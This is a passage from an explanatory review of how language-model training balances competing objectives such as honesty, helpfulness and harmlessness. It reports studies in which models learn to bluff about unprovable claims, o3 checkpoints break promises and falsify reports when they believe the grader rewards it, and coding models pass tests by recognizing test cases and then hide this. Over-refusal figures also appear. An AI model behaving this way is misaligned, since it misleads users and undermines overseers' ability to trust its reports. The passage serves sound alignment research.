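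The dip was much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, one model gave the honest verdict on 26% of buggy programs after 10 steps. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained it on buggy programs alone, the figure was 92%. This suggests that training on correct programs had been crowding out honest verdicts, though there was only one run without them. The correct programs were still necessary, because by step 30 of that run the model labeled every correct program buggy.

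### Why paying more for honesty can backfire

Training on buggy programs also affects verdicts on correct ones. If the honest verdict pays too much, the model learns to say "buggy" even when it is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov derived a ceiling for the ratio:

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} = 1 + \frac{W_o\, c}{s'\, W_t\, b}$$

where $s'$ measures the effect of training on buggy programs on verdicts about correct ones. From measurements before training, they predicted that both code models would reach the ceiling when $pr/b$ was about 2.2.

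The table shows the share of correct programs that each model called correct.

| Model | Before training | After 100 steps, ratio 2 | After 100 steps, ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5 | 74% | 78% | 52% |

The results fit the prediction, though each figure after training comes from one run. At a ratio of 3, the models gave the honest verdict on 93% and 87% of buggy programs, so a test containing only buggy programs would not have shown the harm.

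### The control with random payment

Honesty falls early whether dishonesty will always earn more reward or honesty is only slow to learn. To separate these explanations, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the normal reward with a lottery that ignored whether the model's proof was valid and rewarded the honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the starting success rate. The average reward for the honest verdict was therefore the same under both at first, but getting better at proofs didn't increase it under the lottery.

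On the two-level puzzles, four models trained with the normal reward at a ratio of 0.95 became less honest at first, but their honesty recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The normal-reward models' success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which raised the ratio to about 1.07.

In nine matched pairs of runs that started below a ratio of 1, five of the normal-reward runs ended at least 60% honest, while all nine lottery runs ended at 20% or lower. Honesty could therefore recover when, with practice, it earned more reward than bluffing, provided the model kept attempting proofs for long enough. As in ray interference, the less often a model attempted something, the fewer chances it had to improve at it.

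On the three-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, recovery was too slow for the length of the run. Preparing the model beforehand changed the outcome. The table shows three runs with preparation and three without.

| Starting model | Starting ratio | Lowest honesty | Honesty after 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 0.92 | 4–15% | 20–47% |
| Prepared | 1.07 | At least 67% | 78–82% |

The preparation consisted of 200 training steps that rewarded only valid proofs. Lottery runs that started from the unprepared model ended at 0.2% honest or less. Unprepared models trained with the normal reward did better and were still recovering slowly at the end, so a longer run might have shown that honesty was delayed rather than permanently lost.

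The higher success rate may not explain all of preparation's benefit, because the prepared model had also settled on the possible goals, which weakened the pull towards claiming that a goal follows. All three prepared runs started from the same prepared model and had 200 more training steps in total than the unprepared runs.

A related experiment supports the idea that settling matters. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on the two-level puzzles for 100 steps with generous lottery rewards, then switched to the normal reward with a smaller reward for honesty. The model's success rate was still 76% at the switch, which put the ratio at 0.93. Honesty fell to 29% but ended at 83%.

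### Collapsing into "I don't know"

The same comparison applies to abstention, but now "I don't know" earns a certain reward and answering is the gamble, so a model can collapse into claiming ignorance about problems it could solve. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer.

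Before training, this model was right 70% of the time when it answered. By this comparison, it should keep answering if the penalty is below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. It kept answering in one run with a penalty of about 3, and almost stopped in two runs with a penalty of about 9.

A penalty of 9 corresponds to the 90% confidence target in Kalai and colleagues' proposal. They suggested it for evaluations, where a well-calibrated model would still answer questions it was at least 90% sure of. In training, the same penalty can teach a weaker model to abstain on everything before it learns which questions it can answer.

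### Whether these models were bluffing

Models whose honesty collapsed on the two-level puzzles answered that impossible goals followed, even though their internal activity still distinguished those goals from possible ones. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier to recognize possible goals from the model's internal activity. They then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given one possible and one impossible goal at random, the classifier scored the possible one higher 92% to 99% of the time.

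"Honesty" here means giving the right verdict on buggy programs or impossible goals, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A model that called every program buggy would score 100%.

The reward was also artificial, because Bottman and Oblomkov had an exact checker for the puzzles but deliberately rewarded unproved claims to imitate a test suite that misses bugs. When they rewarded only valid proofs, honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5%. They also left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. They calculated that including it would let honesty survive on the two-level puzzles whenever $r > b$, a weaker condition than $pr > b$.

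The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 reinforcement learning steps at a time. Every code result comes from a single run, as do most of the estimated thresholds. Still, no run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed in any of the seven settings the researchers tried. Before the unprepared three-level runs had finished, they also recorded a prediction that each run with the normal reward had only a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and none of those runs did.

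### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model might be honest in a test only because it believes the test rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers changed what the models believed by fine-tuning them on invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded completing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both versions of the model a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

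| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly followed the grader, and its behaviour depended on the grader much more than the early version's did. A model committed to honesty would have kept its promise in both cases, and one that followed OpenAI's leadership would have broken it more often when leadership wanted the task completed. The late version broke it less often in that case. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

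An evaluation that clearly rewards honesty could therefore give the late version a good score even though that version would lie in other circumstances. The late version broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early version in the same condition, and that result alone would suggest that training had made the model more honest.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of the other authorities in the documents (users, leadership and EU law). Their choices among those three changed much less, so the growing influence was specific to the grader.

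This evidence comes from one training run without safety training, so the released version of o3 may behave differently. The fine-tuning may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

The result still matters for attempts to make models honest by rewarding honesty. An honesty reward, or confession training that grades a model's separate account of its own behaviour, might teach a model like the late version only that honesty is rewarded in that setting. Højmark and colleagues did not test either kind of training. Researchers could apply the same method before and after adding such a reward, and check whether the model still kept its promises when it believed the grader would reward something else.

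## Constraints, separate training and separate rewards

With reweighting and gradient surgery, the objectives still compete for a share of one update. A developer can instead set a limit that one objective must meet, train a separate model for each objective, or reward different parts of a response separately. Each approach reduces this competition, but some of it usually reappears elsewhere.

### A limit on harm

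Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave harmlessness a limit to meet instead of a fixed weight. Crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and for harm, and the researchers trained one model on each set of judgements. The reward model scores helpfulness. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Training then looks for

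$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R] \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] \le c$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $c$ is the limit on the average cost.

A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit. Each update gives helpfulness a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and harm reduction a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The multiplier itself changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C - c)$$

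where $\bar C$ is a running average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment.

In the third round of training, Dai and colleagues started with $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and $c = -3$. Suppose the average cost is 2, which is 5 above the limit. Then $\ln\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, so $\lambda$ becomes 1.22 and the weight on harm reduction goes from 50% to 55%. If the cost stayed at 2, $\lambda$ would grow faster with each update, and the weight on harm reduction would reach about 96% after six updates. Once the average cost drops below −3, $\lambda$ shrinks and the weight on helpfulness rises again.

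Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original 7-billion-parameter model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds. They also rated the final model as more helpful. The multiplier caused only part of this improvement, because the researchers also collected new attack prompts and judgements between rounds.

A first-round test isolated the multiplier's effect better. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Five improved one objective at the expense of the other. The other two, 1 and 2, gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4. In the later GAPO experiments, though, several methods beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

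Separating the judgements also reduced disagreement in the training labels. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but 62% when they had to give one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

Helpfulness and harmlessness still compete under a constraint, because both contribute to every update. The developer chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of a weight, and the weight is learned during training.

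### Competition between prompts

A limit on average harm can make prompts compete instead of objectives, because an extremely cautious answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two responses whose costs are −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

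Peng and colleagues' method counts negative costs as zero, so the average in the example becomes 2.5 and the penalty remains until both responses are safe. They tested it on a model that already met the average limit but gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the prompts. Further training under the average limit didn't make the model safer, whereas training with their method reduced the number of unsafe responses.

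Using a multiplier with GRPO can also bring back unequal reward variance, because the penalty for a rarely broken rule varies little. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that raising one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the total reward. GRPO divides every term by that standard deviation, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine how much weight its constraint gets.

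Girgis and colleagues normalize the reward and each penalty separately before applying the multipliers, much as MO-GRPO does for ordinary rewards. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and a maths task, this kept the models closer to the chosen limits without reducing task performance. They also make the multipliers and the reward's weight sum to 1, so raising one multiplier still lowers at least one of the other weights.

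### Essential and optional criteria

A conditioned reward is given only when a response meets some requirement, such as a length reward given only for correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to rubrics for questions about images. Each rubric labels its criteria as essential or additional. A response gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted sum of all its scores.

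The table shows the effect for a rubric with two essential and three additional criteria, each worth 1 point.

| Response | Essential criteria met | Additional criteria met | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Under the plain sum, A beats B by doing well on all the additional criteria. The gate stops easy additional criteria from making up for a failure on an essential one. Among the responses that pass, the additional criteria still compete with one another.

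A gate makes the training signal sparser. Suppose a rubric has three essential criteria, and the model fully meets each one 30% of the time, independently, and otherwise fails it. Only 2.7% of responses then pass the gate, and about 80% of groups of eight contain no passing response. The model learns nothing from those groups, whereas a plain sum would still reinforce responses that met one or two of the essential criteria. A gate therefore works best when the model already meets the essential criteria reasonably often.

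Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision model on each of three datasets. With their method, the model averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 when the reward depended only on the final answer. The method also changed how the rubric was scored, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gate.

### Separate models, then a merge

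A developer can avoid joint training by giving each objective its own copy of the model and then merging the copies. The merge adds the copies' parameter changes to the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\theta_i$ is the copy trained on objective $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The developer can try new values of $w_i$ without retraining.

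When each objective trains its own copy of the model, the objectives don't interfere during training, but their changes can still conflict when the copies are merged. If one copy raised a parameter by 0.4 and another lowered it by 0.4, averaging the two returns the parameter to its original value. If only one of the two copies changed the parameter, averaging halves the change.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared merging models with training on mixed data as ways to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO and tested three ways of mixing data and a dozen ways of merging. The table shows the mixing and merging methods with the highest overall gains. The honesty score comes from a single hallucination test. The last column measures over-refusal, and a higher score means the model refused fewer harmless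 requests.

| Model and training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama, honesty only | 59.0 | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama, harmlessness only | 58.8 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 |
| Llama, mixed data | 60.1 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Llama, merged | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Mistral, before training | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
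| Mistral, honesty only | 40.6 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Mistral, harmlessness only | 41.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Mistral, mixed data | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Mistral, merged | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. Harmlessness training lowered honesty by 3.2 points on Mistral but only 0.2 on Llama. Honesty training raised the safety score on both models. Their harmlessness score averages safety and over-refusal, and it fell after honesty training only because the models refused more harmless requests.

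On Llama, the reported average relative gain over the three objectives was 10.2% for mixed data and 15.0% for merging. On Mistral, the gains were 1.5% and 3.4%. Two of the averages behind the mixed-data figure for Llama are higher than the individual test scores allow, and correcting them lowers that gain to about 9%. Most of merging's advantage on Llama came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, while its safety score fell slightly. The merging method also matters, since plain averaging of the parameters gained 7.4% on Llama and almost nothing on Mistral, less than the best data mixture on either model.

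On Mistral, the honesty score was 3.2 points lower with mixed data and 3.7 points lower with merging than with training on honesty alone, so the loss occurred even when the objectives were trained separately. On Llama, both approaches scored higher on honesty than training on honesty alone.

### Several teachers for one student

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which *Beyond Teacher Assignment* also used, combines specialists through further training. The student writes its own responses, and the specialist for each domain scores every token. The update makes a token more likely if the specialist gives it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the specialist gives it a lower one. This provides feedback even when the answer is wrong, so it avoids the problem of groups in which no response succeeds.

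*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model, using specialists in maths, code and instruction following. The specialists and the student all started from the same fine-tuned model.

| Method | Maths | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 |
| Three separate specialists | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 32.4 |
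| Joint reinforcement learning | 21.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 29.0 |
| Merged specialists | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 30.5 |
| Ordinary multi-teacher distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 |
| Open-MOPD | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 |

Ordinary distillation recovered only 35.6% of the specialists' improvement over the starting model, less than joint reinforcement learning or the better of two merging methods. The loss was largest in instruction following, where a student taught only by that specialist scored 49.8, about 6 points higher than the student with three teachers.

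Disagreement between the teachers wasn't the main cause. The probabilities from all three differed by more than a factor of 2.7 on only 0.62% of the tokens they all scored. Removing the tokens with the most disagreement lowered the average score.

The larger problem was response length. Instruction-following answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for maths and code. They came from 20.3% of the prompts but supplied 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, which counted every token equally. Open-MOPD made three changes:

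- It weighted tokens so that each domain had an equal share of the loss. This raised the average by 1.17 points, almost entirely through instruction following.
- It moved weight towards domains where the student still differed most from its teacher.
- It recalculated the student's token probabilities before each update, because several updates reused the same responses.

Together, these changes raised the recovery to 83.4%. Gao and colleagues also tried giving more weight to domains with smaller feedback signals. That rule kept adding weight to instruction following after the student had nearly matched its teacher, and training collapsed at step 74. MGDA has a similar weakness.

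In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, however, instruction following dominated the gradient even though it had a similarly small share of the tokens. Gao and colleagues counted tokens and measured the size of the feedback, but did not measure the gradients. A domain's token share alone therefore can't show whether the domain needs more or less weight.

### The seesaw between teachers

Each teacher can affect the student's scores outside its own domain, even when the teachers' shares are balanced. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter students with two teachers, one stronger at maths and the other stronger at science and instruction following. As the maths teacher's share of the prompts grew, the student's scores in science, code and instruction following fell towards that teacher's lower scores. The average maths score changed less. It was 25.1%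 when the maths teacher had its smallest share and peaked at 27.1% when that teacher had about three-quarters of the prompts.

They then swapped the roles, so that the teacher stronger in science taught maths. Giving this teacher more maths prompts raised the student's science, code and instruction-following scores. So the mix of teachers mattered more for these scores than which subject each one taught.

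Li and colleagues attribute this to the student's resemblance to its teacher. When both came from the same base model, training on maths prompts alone also brought the student close to the teacher's level in code. Teachers from a different base model had a narrower effect. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter student, replacing the science teacher's prompts with more prompts for the maths teacher lowered maths accuracy. The science teacher shared the student's base model and was very good at maths, so it had been the more effective teacher.

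When a student learned from the teachers one after the other, its science score rose sharply under the first teacher and fell back after the switch to the maths teacher. Training specialist teachers separately therefore prevents interference while they learn, but the objectives compete again when one student has to learn from all the teachers.

Merging the specialists before distillation can make this easier. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a plain average of image-and-text specialists scored 9.5 points above the base model before any distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also starts from a merged model and gives every specialist equal weight in the loss. With six such specialists, its student recovered 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. The lead was much smaller in a second setting with five domains, where the figures were 97.5%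 and 94.1%.

### Joint and staged training in recent models

Recent model reports differ on whether to train objectives together. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several stages of reinforcement learning that each train instruction following, human preference and tool use together, with safety added in later stages. The developers found that when they trained one capability alone, the model often learned to exploit that capability's reward and got worse at behaviours the training didn't cover. Between stages, they looked for the model's weakest behaviours and changed the data to address them.

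These losses differ from crowding out within a sum of objectives, because the training stage didn't reward the behaviours that declined. *ACLArena* (2026) also found that training an agent on one task after another caused uneven forgetting.

Other developers train specialists separately. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling five specialists into one student, because merging models or fine-tuning on one domain after another often improves one domain at another's expense. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists in the same way. These teachers, with 250 billion parameters each, couldn't all fit on the accelerators at once, so the system loaded them one at a time as needed.

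These reports explain the developers' choices but are weak evidence that one order of training is better than another, because, as *ACLArena* points out, such reports rarely compare alternatives under controlled conditions.

### A separate reward for an honest report

Confession training, which OpenAI researchers described in December 2025, separates the rewards within a single exchange. The model answers, then writes a report on its answer, and the reward for the report depends only on the report's honesty.

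Suppose a coding model passes its tests by writing code that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem. If one combined score penalized admitting this, the model could score higher by hiding it. If the code and the model's report on it are rewarded separately, an honest report earns its own reward without reducing the reward for the code. The reward for honesty then doesn't have to outweigh the reward for success on the task.

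The reward for the main answer stays the same, however, so the model has as much incentive to cheat on the tests as before. A user who sees only the answer doesn't benefit directly from the honest report. Developers could take the further step of using the report to find the cheating and correct the task reward. But if they lowered the reward for an answer because the model admitted to cheating on it, the model would again have an incentive to hide the cheating.

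The report also needs a grader that can recognize a false account. A grader that misses the cheating may reward a report that denies it. And because the same parameters produce the answer and the report, training on one can still change the other, even though their rewards are never added together.
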